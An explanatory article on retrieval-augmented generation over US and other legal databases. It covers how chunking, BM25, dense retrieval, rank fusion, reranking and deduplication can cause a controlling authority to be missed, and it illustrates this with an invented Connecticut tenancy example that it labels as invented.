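# Retrieval-augmented generation over legal databases: relevance, deduplication and the risk of missing authorities

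## What does a legal research system do, and what does it mean to miss an authority?

Legal research means finding the law that bears on a question and checking that it is still valid. An authority is any source of law that a court may rely on, such as a court decision, a statute or a regulation. Since the 1970s, lawyers in the United States have done much of this research in online databases, chiefly Westlaw and Lexis, by typing a search and reading through a list of results. In late 2023, the owners of both databases introduced tools that take a question in ordinary English and return a written answer with citations (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2025).

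The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. A language model on its own has only its "parametric memory", the patterns that training left in its parameters, and cannot reliably point to a source. RAG addresses this by giving the model the text of the documents along with the question, an approach that Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, traces to a 2020 paper by researchers at Facebook AI. The database owner can also add new decisions without retraining the model.

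If the search does not retrieve a decision, the answer will omit it unless the model happens to reproduce it from training. Because of the way courts are organised, one missing decision can reverse the result.

### Precedent and the hierarchy of courts

The United States is a common-law country, where earlier decisions carry weight in later cases. Under the principle of *stare decisis* ("to stand by things decided"), a court must follow some earlier decisions and may disregard others. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a handout for law students at Georgetown, sets out the rules. The federal courts form three layers: 94 district courts, which hold trials; 12 regional courts of appeals and one specialised one; and the Supreme Court. A court's decision binds the lower courts within its area. A ruling of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit therefore binds a federal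 trial judge in North Carolina but not one in Ohio, which belongs to the Sixth Circuit. A federal trial court's decision binds no other court.

Courts of appeals usually sit in panels of three judges, and when the full court rehears a case ("en banc"), its decision binds later panels. A court also tends to follow its own earlier decisions, though it may depart from them for good reason. Each state has its own court system, mostly with the same three layers, and federal trial and appeals courts do not bind state courts. Software cannot reliably infer a court's rank from its name, because the Court of Appeals is the middle court in Virginia and the highest court in New York.

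A controlling authority is one that is still in force and that the court deciding the case must follow. A court may consider a persuasive authority and choose to follow it, but is "never obligated to do so", according to Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide*. The same decision can be controlling in one state and only persuasive in another, so a reader can't determine its status from the text without knowing which court will hear the case.

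A decision can also lose that status. A higher court may reverse it on appeal in the same case, as the Alaska Supreme Court did in *Chizmar v. Mackie* (1995), when it rejected a trial judge's ruling on damages for emotional distress. A later court may overrule a decision in a different case, as the US Supreme Court did in *Dobbs* (2022), which ended the "undue burden" test for abortion laws that *Casey* had applied. A legislature may also supersede a decision by statute. After the Supreme Court found a time limit in the False Claims Act ambiguous in *Graham County*, Congress amended the act. All three examples came up when Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools in 2024. One tool attributed the rejected Alaskan ruling to the state's Supreme Court, and another applied the abandoned abortion test. Lexis's tool avoided an error on the amended time limit.

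In each of these situations, the text of the old decision does not change. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) argues that search software therefore cannot detect, by comparing texts, that a legal event has changed a rule's validity. Lawyers instead use a citator, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, which lists later decisions citing a case and indicates whether they weakened or overruled it. According to Widener Law's research guide, KeyCite's most serious flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, so its other points may still stand. Emory Libraries warn that free databases often have no citator, because citators require editorial work.

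### One question on its way through the system

In an invented example, a tenant in Hartford, Connecticut, has stopped paying rent because his heating does not work. He told the landlord about the problem only by text message. The landlord sues in the Superior Court, which Justia's *Connecticut Case Law* describes as the state's general trial court. The Appellate Court and the Connecticut Supreme Court are above it. The tenant's lawyer asks a research tool whether a Connecticut tenant may withhold rent over broken heating after notifying the landlord only by text message.

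Three decisions matter. They and the rules in them are inventions too, and do not describe the law of either state:

- In 2023 a Superior Court judge in Hartford accepted a text message about a failed boiler as sufficient notice.
- In 2009 the Connecticut Appellate Court, in a dispute over a burst pipe, held that a tenant must send a letter to the address in the lease before withholding rent. The holding takes up two paragraphs of a long opinion on damages.
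- In 2021 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled for a tenant who had reported broken heating by text message.

Only the 2009 decision is controlling. The Hartford judge overlooked it in 2023 because neither side had cited it. The Massachusetts decision comes from a higher court than the other two, but it is not binding in Connecticut.

Before anyone asks a question, the provider splits every decision in the database into chunks, passages short enough for the software to index and fetch separately, and builds an index of them. For lexical retrieval, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, the index records which words occur where. For dense retrieval, a model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The 2009 decision might yield forty chunks, one of which contains the rule about the letter.

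When the question arrives, the system turns it into one or more searches and runs them against one or more databases. Suppose this produces 200 candidate chunks. The system ranks them and often passes the best to a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each candidate together. The Hartford decision of 2023 and the Massachusetts decision rank highest, since both are about heating and text messages. The chunk from 2009 ranks fourteenth because it shares little with the question beyond the words "tenant", "rent" and "notice".

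Some of the candidates are copies. Two databases may hold the same decision under different references, called parallel citations, and the text of the copies may differ slightly. The system tries to remove the duplicates so that one decision does not take up several places. Here it removes two copies ranked above the 2009 decision, which moves up to twelfth.

The system then applies a cut-off, keeping the top *k* results (ten in this example) and discarding the rest, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and more text costs more. The model receives the ten chunks and the question. It writes that a Connecticut court accepted notice by text message in 2023 and that the highest court of Massachusetts took the same view in 2021, and it links to both decisions. The links work and the descriptions are correct, but if the landlord's lawyer finds the 2009 decision, the tenant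 will probably lose.

A plain search might well have prevented this. If the tenant's lawyer had searched one database's Appellate Court decisions for "withhold rent" and "notice", the search might have returned thirty decisions, including the one from 2009. That decision could still have ranked twelfth, but the lawyer would have been able to read down to it.

Real products are more elaborate than this outline, and outsiders see only parts of them. The three commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues examined displayed the documents they had retrieved, but not which passages went to the model, so even a careful tester could not always tell which step had failed. Current systems also tend to be agents, in which a language model chooses its own searches and other tool calls over many steps. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a test of agents on questions of US law, Anthropic's Claude Fable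 5 made about 40 tool calls per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made about 173, and their scores were similar. An agent that tried "written notice" in a second search could well find the 2009 decision. But it may not search again if the first results look sufficient, as they do in the Hartford example. According to *MAP-Law* (2026), many legal agents still rely on a single search or fetch a fixed amount of evidence, whether or not a decisive element is missing.

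### Recall, precision and the case that decides the matter

Precision and recall measure how well a search has done. Precision is the share of the documents it found that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that it found.

precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents found

recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the database

Suppose the database holds 25 decisions relevant to the Hartford question, including the one from 2009. The table compares three possible searches. Search A is the one described above.

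| Search | Decisions kept | Relevant ones among them | Precision | Recall | Includes the 2009 decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100% | 40% | no |
| B | 40 | 24 | 60% | 96% | no |
| C | 10 | 4 | 40% | 16% | yes |

All ten cases that Search A returned were relevant, but they did not include the 2009 decision, which decides the matter. Search B found every relevant decision except that one. Search C did worst on both measures, yet it was the only search to find the decision the tenant's lawyer needed. The formulas give every relevant decision the same weight, whether or not it binds the court, so a high average is little evidence that a search found the controlling authority. A tester can check for this by calculating recall for controlling authorities alone. The example has only one such authority, so recall would be either zero or 100%.

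Keeping more results never lowers recall, and a system that returned the whole database would reach 100%. But neither the lawyer nor the model could work through that many results, so the system needs a cut-off, and what matters is which decisions fall below it. The example also assumes that there are 25 relevant decisions, whereas with a real question nobody starts out with the complete list.

### Invented, misdescribed and missing cases

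The best-known failure of AI in law is the invented case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in 2023, two lawyers had filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist.

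A misdescribed case is harder to catch because the citation leads to a real decision, and the reader has to open it to find the error. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's tool, for instance, one answer was that the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* had treated collateral handed to a lender as a return of part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. Such errors do reach judges. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal court of appeals, found in February that a lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief and had not checked it. The brief contained quotations and assertions that the cases did not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

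RAG should make invented cases rarer, since the model is given real ones to work from. De Martim argues that RAG systems now tend to fail instead by citing real documents that are out of date or incomplete. The argument is theoretical and based mainly on legislation, with no measurements of how common these failures are.

When a system leaves out a real case, the answer contains no citation to it that a reader could check. A colleague checking the Hartford answer would find both citations genuine and both summaries accurate. A citator would not help much either, because it would list documents that cite the 2023 decision, and the missing authority dates from 2009. Following citations backwards would not find it, because the 2023 decision does not cite it. The colleague would have to know the older decision already or search for it afresh.

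The model also cannot tell that an authority is missing, because it receives ten chunks and nothing to indicate that a twelfth existed. It may answer even when the correct option is visibly absent. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and a choice of holdings, removed the correct holding from 1,670 questions, and added the option "none of these". Six generative models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. This was a multiple-choice test rather than legal research, where models are not given a "none of these" option by default.

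An answer that misses an authority can still look well supported. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) examined 371 answers to civil-law questions by Gemma, a Google model. All 371 reached the right conclusion without citing the right article of the statute, and 241 cited at least one other article instead. The missing authorities were statutes, not court decisions, but a reader who takes a citation as a sign of care would be misled in the same way by either.

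Error statistics can also leave out omissions. Charlotin's labels for the January 2026 entries are fabricated, false quotes, misrepresented and outdated, which all describe something the filing contains. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was accurate but did not fully address the question. The hallucination rates they found for commercial tools, 17% to 33% of queries, therefore include a missing case only where the omission made the answer false or led the tool to cite something inapplicable. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) treated incompleteness as a failure separate from hallucination, but grouped it with wordy and irrelevant output. Experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a RAG application, and found problems in 66% of the answers. They had given it a small set of relevant briefs, so they were probably well placed to notice what was missing,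 unlike most lawyers who search a national database.

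## How does a system decide which cases are relevant?

In the Hartford example, the chunk that decided the matter ranked fourteenth. Several calculations produce such a rank, and most measure only how similar two texts are. They differ mainly in what counts as similar.

In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) compared most of these calculations on the same questions. They had a language model write questions from real Canadian decisions, in the voice of a lawyer or a layperson, and told it not to quote the decision or mention names or dates. Law students and a paralegal then used ordinary research tools, such as Westlaw and the Canadian legal database CanLII, to look for decisions that answered each question. This produced 532 questions with about six correct decisions each. The search collection held 1,117 documents, mostly court decisions, averaging 7,550 words. The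 researchers tested 46 combinations of search method, chunk size and embedding model (the model that turns text into vectors). One of their main measures was recall@10, the share of the correct decisions that appear among the first ten results.

### Cutting decisions into chunks

Most RAG systems rank chunks of decisions rather than whole decisions, so it matters where the text is split. Zhao and colleagues used a common method that sets a maximum number of characters per chunk and, where possible, splits the text at the end of a paragraph or sentence. A decision of average length yields roughly 50 chunks with a maximum of 1,024 characters and about six with a maximum of 8,192.

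Splitting a decision into chunks separates each passage from the text around it. In the 2009 decision, the two paragraphs about the letter might mention rent while the phrase "withhold rent" appears a page earlier. A search of whole decisions counts those words together, but a search of chunks counts them separately, so neither chunk scores well. This is one way a plain database search can find a decision that a RAG system misses. The Canadian results fit this explanation. BM25, the usual formula for lexical retrieval, had a recall@10 of 0.193 when it scored whole documents, 0.152 with chunks of 4,096 characters and 0.113 with chunks of 1,024. Larger chunks usually helped dense retrieval too, but with Google's Gemini Embedding 2, recall fell from 0.449 to 0.373 when the chunks grew from 4,096 to 8,192 characters.

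A chunk can also come from the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, which repeat the same clauses under different names. More than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement. For a question about the company Evelozcity's agreement, the top result was the heading of another company's agreement. The researchers had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters and put the summary in front of each of its chunks. This roughly halved the error rate across four sets of contracts and privacy policies. Summaries built to a legal expert's specification were no better overall than generic ones.

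The 95% figure does not apply to case law, where a question seldom concerns one named document. But Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* that courts restate the same rules in many decisions. A chunk that restates a rule may not show which court wrote it. Adding the court and year to each chunk would be a simple remedy. *StrucChunk* (2026) goes further by splitting a legal document along its nested provisions and putting the context from the levels above in front of each one, so that each clause stays whole and its place in the structure is clear.

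### Matching words: BM25

BM25 gives a text a score for each word of the question and adds up the scores. In a common version, the formula is:

score = sum over the question's words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the text, L is the length of the text, and A is the average length of all texts in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words:

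IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

N is the number of texts in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter, respectively. *When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese case law, sets k₁ to 1.2 and b to 0.75.

Suppose the index for the Hartford question holds 100,000 chunks, of which 4,000 contain "rent" and 200 contain "heating". In a chunk of average length, one occurrence of "rent" adds 3.2 points and one occurrence of "heating" adds 6.2. A second occurrence of "heating" raises its total to 8.5, but further repetition can't raise it above 13.7, because the fraction levels off. In a chunk twice the average length, two occurrences of "heating" add only 6.7.

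The 2009 chunk scores only on common words like "rent" and "tenant", so chunks about heating outrank it. Its most important word, "letter", adds nothing to its score because the question does not contain that word. Similarly, a chunk that mentions only a "boiler" gets no points for "heating".

### Matching meaning: dense retrieval

Dense retrieval can connect "boiler" with "heating", since an embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. These typically consist of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. When a question arrives, the system computes its vector and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

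similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. This sum is then divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that only their direction affects the result. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

In a simplified example, each text has two numbers, one for how much it concerns tenancies and one for how much it concerns heating. If the question is (0.6, 0.8) and the Hartford decision of 2023 is (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.96. The 2009 chunk, which has nothing to do with heating, might be (1, 0) and would score 0.6. The individual numbers in a real embedding have no such readable meaning, but different facts still lower a chunk's similarity to the question, even when the chunk contains the legal rule the lawyer needs.

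Dense retrieval is also weak on exact terms. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* describes a search tool built for the New Jersey public defender's office. The tool uses embeddings to search the office's own briefs and guidance rather than case law. Experienced defenders tried it with 194 queries, and queries suited to keyword search had the highest rate of unhelpful results, 38%. Many lawyers type such queries out of habit, because older commercial databases were built around them. One defender searched for "reverse 404b". Rule 404(b) concerns evidence of a person's past acts, which prosecutors typically use against a defendant. In the reverse form, the defence uses another person's past acts to clear the defendant. The embedding models returned only passages on the ordinary rule.

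### What one vector cannot hold

Some of these failures may be inherent in the method. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on what a search with one vector per text can return. Take n documents, each with a vector of d numbers and length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is some query that scores all k of them above all the others, by a gap of at least 2γ. Then:

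number of possible sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof compares volumes. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required gap means any two of these vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Dividing the large ball's volume by a small ball's volume gives the maximum number of sets.

With γ at 0.1, which the researchers consider about normal in practice, a collection of a million documents needs at least 52 numbers per vector for every set of ten documents to be retrievable. The minimum rises to 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers. When the researchers optimised vectors directly for a small case, they needed more than four times the minimum.

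The theorem is less of an obstacle for legal research than it may seem, because a lawyer who reads ten results needs far fewer than 4,096 numbers by this bound, and nobody needs every conceivable set of ten decisions. An experiment by the same researchers is more worrying. They wrote 50,000 short profiles of invented people, listing what each person liked, and asked questions such as who likes apples. Exactly two profiles were correct for each question. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles within the first 100 results, whereas BM25 was close to perfect. The models also failed on a version with only 46 profiles, which would fit into vectors of 12 numbers, so vector size can't be the whole explanation.

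BM25 did well because the question and the profile used the same word. When the researchers replaced the words in the 46 profiles with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, one of the embedding models, dropped by 39%. Like the profiles, a legal opinion often deals with several unrelated points, and a single vector has to represent all the points that fall in the same chunk.

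### Merging the lists and reranking

Since the two methods miss different things, many systems run both and merge the results, an arrangement known as hybrid search. The scores themselves are not comparable, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1 and BM25 scores have no such ceiling. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the positions:

score = sum over the lists of 1 ÷ (60 + rank)

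The constant 60 is a convention and the default in *Result Fusion*, part of the documentation for the PyTerrier search software library. A decision that comes first in one list and is absent from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164, while one that comes fiftieth in both scores 2/110, or 0.0182, and so ranks higher. Any decision among the first 61 of both lists beats one that only a single method found, however high that method placed it. Favouring decisions that both methods find is sensible on average, but it works against a controlling authority that only the word search finds. The formula can also merge lists from different databases.

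Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, reported that fusion consistently did better than any individual system. In the Canadian test, however, merging the dense retrieval list with BM25's lowered recall@10 from 0.359 to 0.299 with the Qwen embedding model and chunks of 1,024 characters. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the poor quality of the BM25 list. Fusion seems to help when both lists are reasonably good.

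A reranker can correct some retrieval errors. It processes the question and a candidate document together, so it can take account of how the words relate, for example who entered whose home, but it is too slow to run on a whole database. Zhao and colleagues therefore fetched four times as many documents as they meant to keep and used the reranker to choose among them. In their full results, reranking raised the recall@10 of plain dense retrieval in eleven of twelve direct comparisons. The exception was the strongest configuration, where recall fell from 0.449 to 0.422. Ordering the hybrid list with a reranker instead of the fusion formula raised recall from 0.299 to 0.364, about the same as for dense retrieval with reranking.

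Rerankers do not transfer well to every kind of legal search. In the public defenders study, the researchers checked six ready-made rerankers against the defenders' own judgements. Most results were relevant, so accepting all of them gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80.3%. Only one reranker did better, and only slightly. Training the best reranker on the defenders' judgements improved it significantly.

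A reranker also cannot restore a decision missing from its candidates, so developers try to make the candidate list as complete as possible. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) describe their entry to COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing. In one task, the organisers remove all citations from a Canadian decision and the software has to find the cases it cited. The team took the top 1,000 results from BM25 and the top 1,000 from dense retrieval, which together contained 99.1% of the cited cases on development data.

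That number is easy to misread because two lists of 1,000 could cover up to a quarter of the 7,708 cases in the training corpus. No language model would be given 2,000 decisions, and the competition allowed only five answers per query. To choose those five, the team trained a ranking model on 34 features, including fusion scores, similarity between sections of the two decisions, and how often other cases had cited the candidate. The fusion scores were the most informative features. On the test data, the final five contained 33.7% of the cited cases, compared with 42.1% for the winning team. The great majority of the losses came after the first search, when the system had to shorten its list.

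### Searching again with a draft answer

Another approach is to improve the query. Zhao and colleagues tested a method in which a language model drafts an answer from the first results and the system then searches with both the question and the draft, for three rounds. A draft tends to use the vocabulary of court decisions, which a layperson's question lacks. The method raised recall@10 over plain dense retrieval in all eight direct comparisons, by between 0.7 and 4.2 percentage points. The best of all 46 configurations used the method and reached 0.456, but the same embedding model scored 0.449 without it. Drafting therefore accounts for very little of the gap between 0.456 and BM25's 0.193.

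Zheng and colleagues had a model identify the legal issue in a question and suggest rules that might apply, then added this text to the search query. On American bar exam questions, this raised recall@10 by 6.3 points for BM25 and by 8.9 points for E5-large-v2, a dense model. Paraphrasing the question did not help. In the public defenders study, a similar technique, used without further training, improved recall for smaller embedding models but reduced it for larger ones.

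In the Hartford case, reasoning of this kind might produce the sentence "a tenant must give proper written notice before withholding rent", which is much closer to the 2009 decision than the original question was. A draft based on the first ten results is riskier because all ten concern heating or text messages, and repeating them would steer the next search towards similar results. Zhao and colleagues partly guard against this by instructing their model to name any aspect of the question that the passages do not cover.

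### Why the tests disagree

Tao and colleagues found the opposite of the Canadian result on LeCaRD-v2, a set of Chinese cases, where BM25 did better than all three dense models they tried, at least near the top of the list. Zheng and colleagues got both outcomes in one study, depending on the test set. Besides COLIEE, they used CLERC, in which the query is a passage from an American decision and the system must find the case cited there. They also built two new sets, one from bar exam questions and one from questions about state housing statutes. For each set, they measured the word overlap between the query and the correct text on a scale from 0 to 1, giving rare words more weight.

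| Test set | Query | Texts searched | Word overlap | BM25 | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLIEE | whole decision | 5,616 | 0.27 | 38% | 33% |
| CLERC | passage from a decision | 1.8 million | 0.26 | 12% | 7% |
| Bar exam | invented case with a question | 857,000 | 0.07 | 5% | 7% |
| Housing statutes | short question | 11,000 to 156,000 per jurisdiction | 0.09 | 41% | 51% |
| Zhao and colleagues | question from lawyer or layperson | 1,117 | not measured | 19% | 33–45% |
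| LeCaRD-v2 | description of a dispute | 55,192 | not measured | 38% | 19–31% |

The percentages are recall among the first ten results, or the first 50 for LeCaRD-v2. For housing statutes, a search counted as successful if it found at least one correct statute. The dense column shows results without reranking or draft answers.

The type of query explains much of the difference between the two methods. BM25 did better when the query was an excerpt from a court decision, and dense retrieval did better when the query was a question worded differently from the decision. The Canadian questions are of the second type by design, because the model that wrote them was instructed not to quote the decision. Plain dense retrieval also did better on questions written in a lawyer's voice than on those in a layperson's, so wording matters for both methods.

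Word overlap cannot be the whole explanation, though. Zheng and colleagues also tested two general-knowledge sets whose overlap was just as high as that of COLIEE and CLERC, and dense retrieval won on both, by 69% to 40% and by 56% to 33%. The obvious difference is length. The general-knowledge passages average about 100 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of a word), while the COLIEE decisions average almost 6,800. Many embedding models process only the first 512 tokens, whereas BM25 counts every word. Alshehri and colleagues found that rerankers did not improve their results because the same limit cut off the court's analysis and decision. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting every document into chunks and giving each chunk its own vector.

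The size of the collection does not predict which method performs better. BM25 did better on collections of 5,616 and 1.8 million decisions, while dense retrieval did better on collections of 1,117 and 857,000 documents. Size probably affects how much either method finds, because a larger collection contains more texts that look relevant but aren't. Ten results are almost 1% of the Canadian collection but a far smaller share of a national database, so the recall of 0.456 there may well overstate what a commercial product would achieve. None of the tests in the table can confirm this, because none ran the same questions on collections of different sizes.

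The dense models also differ in quality. On the public version of the defenders' data, recall among the first five results ranged from 19% for an older, small embedding model to 37% for the best recent one. The Canadian test used several strong recent models, which may partly explain why dense retrieval did better there.

Even on a single test set, which retrieval method finds more of the relevant cases can depend on how many results are counted. On LeCaRD-v2, BM25 found 38.3% of the relevant cases in its first 50 results, while the best dense model, which its developers had trained on legal texts, found 30.7%. In the first 1,000 results, BM25 found 77.3% and the same dense model found 84.5%. On such data, a system that passes ten chunks directly to a language model would do better with BM25, but one that collects a thousand candidates for a good reranker might do better with the dense model.

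BM25's low score in the Canadian test is also a poor guide to what a lawyer would find with a plain search. The software received the whole question, including an added opening sentence that named the asker's province, and treated every word as a search term. A lawyer picks a few terms, restricts the search to one court, looks at the results and tries again. None of the recall figures here measures that kind of search.

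### Same topic, different legal question

All of these methods can return texts that are on the right topic but don't address the legal question. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a person writes that an ex-partner keeps coming back into the house after being told no, even after the police became involved, and asks whether there is a real penalty and how to stop it. Two of the systems returned a passage about police officers who entered a suspect's trailer without permission during a murder investigation in 1991. That passage also involves an uninvited entry into a home, but the police are the ones entering, and the legal question is how far their powers go. Another system returned a passage about a man who abused and threatened his partner in the stairwell of an apartment building, which is closer in subject but does not discuss anyone entering a home uninvited.

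The passages are topically relevant because they share people, places and events with the question. A decision is legally relevant only if it helps to answer the question of law, and its facts may look quite different. In *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law*, Vishnuprabha, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) argue that lawyers search by legal issue while most software matches facts. They pair two appeals as an example. In one, a member of parliament had lost his seat after a conviction. In the other, a court had cancelled a man's bail because his advocate had asked for more time. The facts have little in common, but both cases concern an appeal court's power to suspend a sentence or conviction. The burst pipe of 2009 and the broken heating in Hartford are related in the same way. Even a decision on the right issue may be useless if a higher court has since overruled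 it.

They propose having a language model turn the facts into legal questions, then searching with those. In the Hartford case, "What form must a tenant's notice take?" would find the 2009 decision far more readily than a query about heating. The researchers report a mean average precision, a measure of how high the relevant cases rank, of 0.36, compared with an earlier best of 0.157 on Indian cases. But they searched only 50 judgments, about 35 of which were relevant to one of their 15 queries, while the full dataset has about 2,800. Much of the improvement could come from the smaller collection.

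## How are duplicate decisions removed, and what can be lost?

In the Hartford example, the system removed two copies that ranked above the 2009 decision, which moved the decision from fourteenth place to twelfth. If the system had found two more copies, the decision would have come tenth and been passed to the model. Removing duplicates can therefore help a controlling authority reach the model, but it can also delete one if the software wrongly treats two different rulings as copies.

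### Why one decision exists in many copies

The US Supreme Court releases each opinion in four successive versions: a bench opinion, a slip opinion that may already contain corrections, a preliminary print with page numbers, and a bound volume. Where the versions differ, the later one counts. *Judges Revising Opinions after Their Release*, a post on a legal citation blog, describes how many American courts revise opinions before final publication without announcing it. In 2011 the Supreme Court silently replaced ten files on its website, all to fix small errors such as "polite remainder" for "polite reminder". But in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) it removed a long footnote from the majority opinion. Other courts are more open about revisions, and Oregon's courts keep a public list of opinions they have amended since release.

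A single decision can also have several citations. Some state courts began giving each decision a neutral citation, which does not depend on any publisher's books. Many of those courts still required lawyers to cite the printed volume and page as well, according to the blog page *Archive for the 'Neutral citations' Category*. Westlaw and Lexis also add their own identifiers.

Databases collect the same decision from several places. CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, combines court websites, scanned books and donated collections. Free Law Project's *Why are some search results repeated?* explains that the software merges most of the overlap automatically. But if one copy has different or better metadata, both stay in the database until they can be merged more carefully. CourtListener also keeps every revision it finds on a court's website.

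Suppose a system holds four copies of the 2023 Hartford decision, and three chunks of each copy match the question well. Those twelve chunks are enough to fill all ten places. The Massachusetts decision now drops out along with the one from 2009, and the model receives only chunks of a single trial court ruling. Copies not recognized as duplicates also count as separate documents when a system combines several rankings.

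### Matching the records

Comparing the details of each case instead of its text is the least computationally intensive way to find copies. In *Want to Merge Millions of Legal Opinions?*, Lissner describes how Free Law Project did this with about 1.6 million files donated by the company Lawbox.

The details first had to be in a standard form. To read a citation, the software looked for the name of a known reporter (a series of published decisions), then searched on either side of it for the volume, page and year. This makes "561 U.S. 358" and "561 US 358" the same record, and a list of parallel citations can link that record to the decision's other references. Courts were harder to identify, because although about 500 text patterns matched most of them, some files gave the court as "D. Alabama", a district that has not existed since 1824. For those files, the software looked up where the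 judge usually sat.

It then searched CourtListener for possible duplicates of each file. In most cases, CourtListener had nothing from the same court and period, so the file was new. Otherwise the software took these steps:

1. It looked for decisions of the same court, issued within 15 days of the new one, with matching words in the case name. If there were none, it tried the docket number (the court's file number for the case) and then the citation.
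2. It compared docket numbers, then case names. If there was only one candidate and its name had the same words in the same order, the software treated it as a duplicate.
3. If that failed, it counted how often each word occurred in both texts and computed the cosine similarity of the counts. A true duplicate usually scored about 98%, a dissent in the same case about 97%, and an unrelated decision below 90%.
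4. A person decided the few remaining cases.

Only one percentage point separates the score of a copy from that of a dissent, and Lissner notes that extra words in a file's header can distort the score. The date window can miss a copy with the wrong month. It can also wrongly include an amended opinion issued ten days after the original, with the same court, parties and docket number.

### Comparing the texts

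Exact hashing turns each text into a short fingerprint, and identical texts get identical fingerprints. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so the method never matches two different texts, but it misses copies with a different header. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Schelpe (2026) found that removing exact duplicates reduced a clean collection of 22.2 million passages by only 0.16%. The reduction was 24% in a small collection of revised Wikipedia articles, successive versions of scientific papers, and online questions and answers. Case law also exists in many versions, so it may be closer to the second collection, but neither collection contained case law.

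MinHash finds texts that are almost the same. It first breaks each text into overlapping sequences of characters or words, called shingles. The measure of likeness is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of shingles:

J = shingles in both texts ÷ shingles in either text

Comparing full sets of shingles for millions of decisions would take too long, so MinHash estimates J instead. A hash function gives every shingle a random-looking number, and the software keeps only the lowest number from each text. The lowest number across both texts is equally likely to come from any of their shingles, and the two texts have the same lowest number only if they share the shingle it comes from. The chance of a match is therefore J, and the share of matches across 100 different hash functions is a good estimate of it.

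Even so, the software can't check every pair. It divides the 100 numbers into, say, 20 bands of five and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole band. The chance of that is:

1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

For two texts with J = 0.9 this is practically certain, while for J = 0.3 it is about 5%.

A third method compares embeddings and treats two chunks as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. It can catch a paraphrase that shares few shingles with the original. But Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang (2026) point out in *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* that a single vector may not distinguish a duplicate from another chunk on the same topic. They compared several filters on 2,067 Wikipedia passages with 10,570 questions, splitting the passages into chunks in 18 ways. Their own filter uses a model that processes two chunks together,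 and takes a vote across the five nearest chunks.

| Filter | Chunks removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.4% |
| Exact match, ignoring case and spacing | 0.6% | 71.5% |
| MinHash, threshold 0.8 | 0.9% | 71.5% |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.8 | 8.4% | 71.2% |
| Same set of names, places and dates | 6.4% | 70.6% |
| Le Huy and colleagues' own filter | 9.8% | 70.0% |

Recall, measured here as the share of the correct passage's words that the retrieved chunks contained, barely changed. But this is an average over thousands of questions, so it could stay almost the same even if the one chunk that states a controlling rule were lost.

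The filter based on names looks especially risky because two opinions in one lawsuit name the same parties, the same court and often the same statute, even in the passages where they disagree. Yet this filter performed best in Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual's *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering* (2026), shrinking the index by 27% to 36% in several setups with little loss in retrieval quality.

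### Different rulings that look like copies

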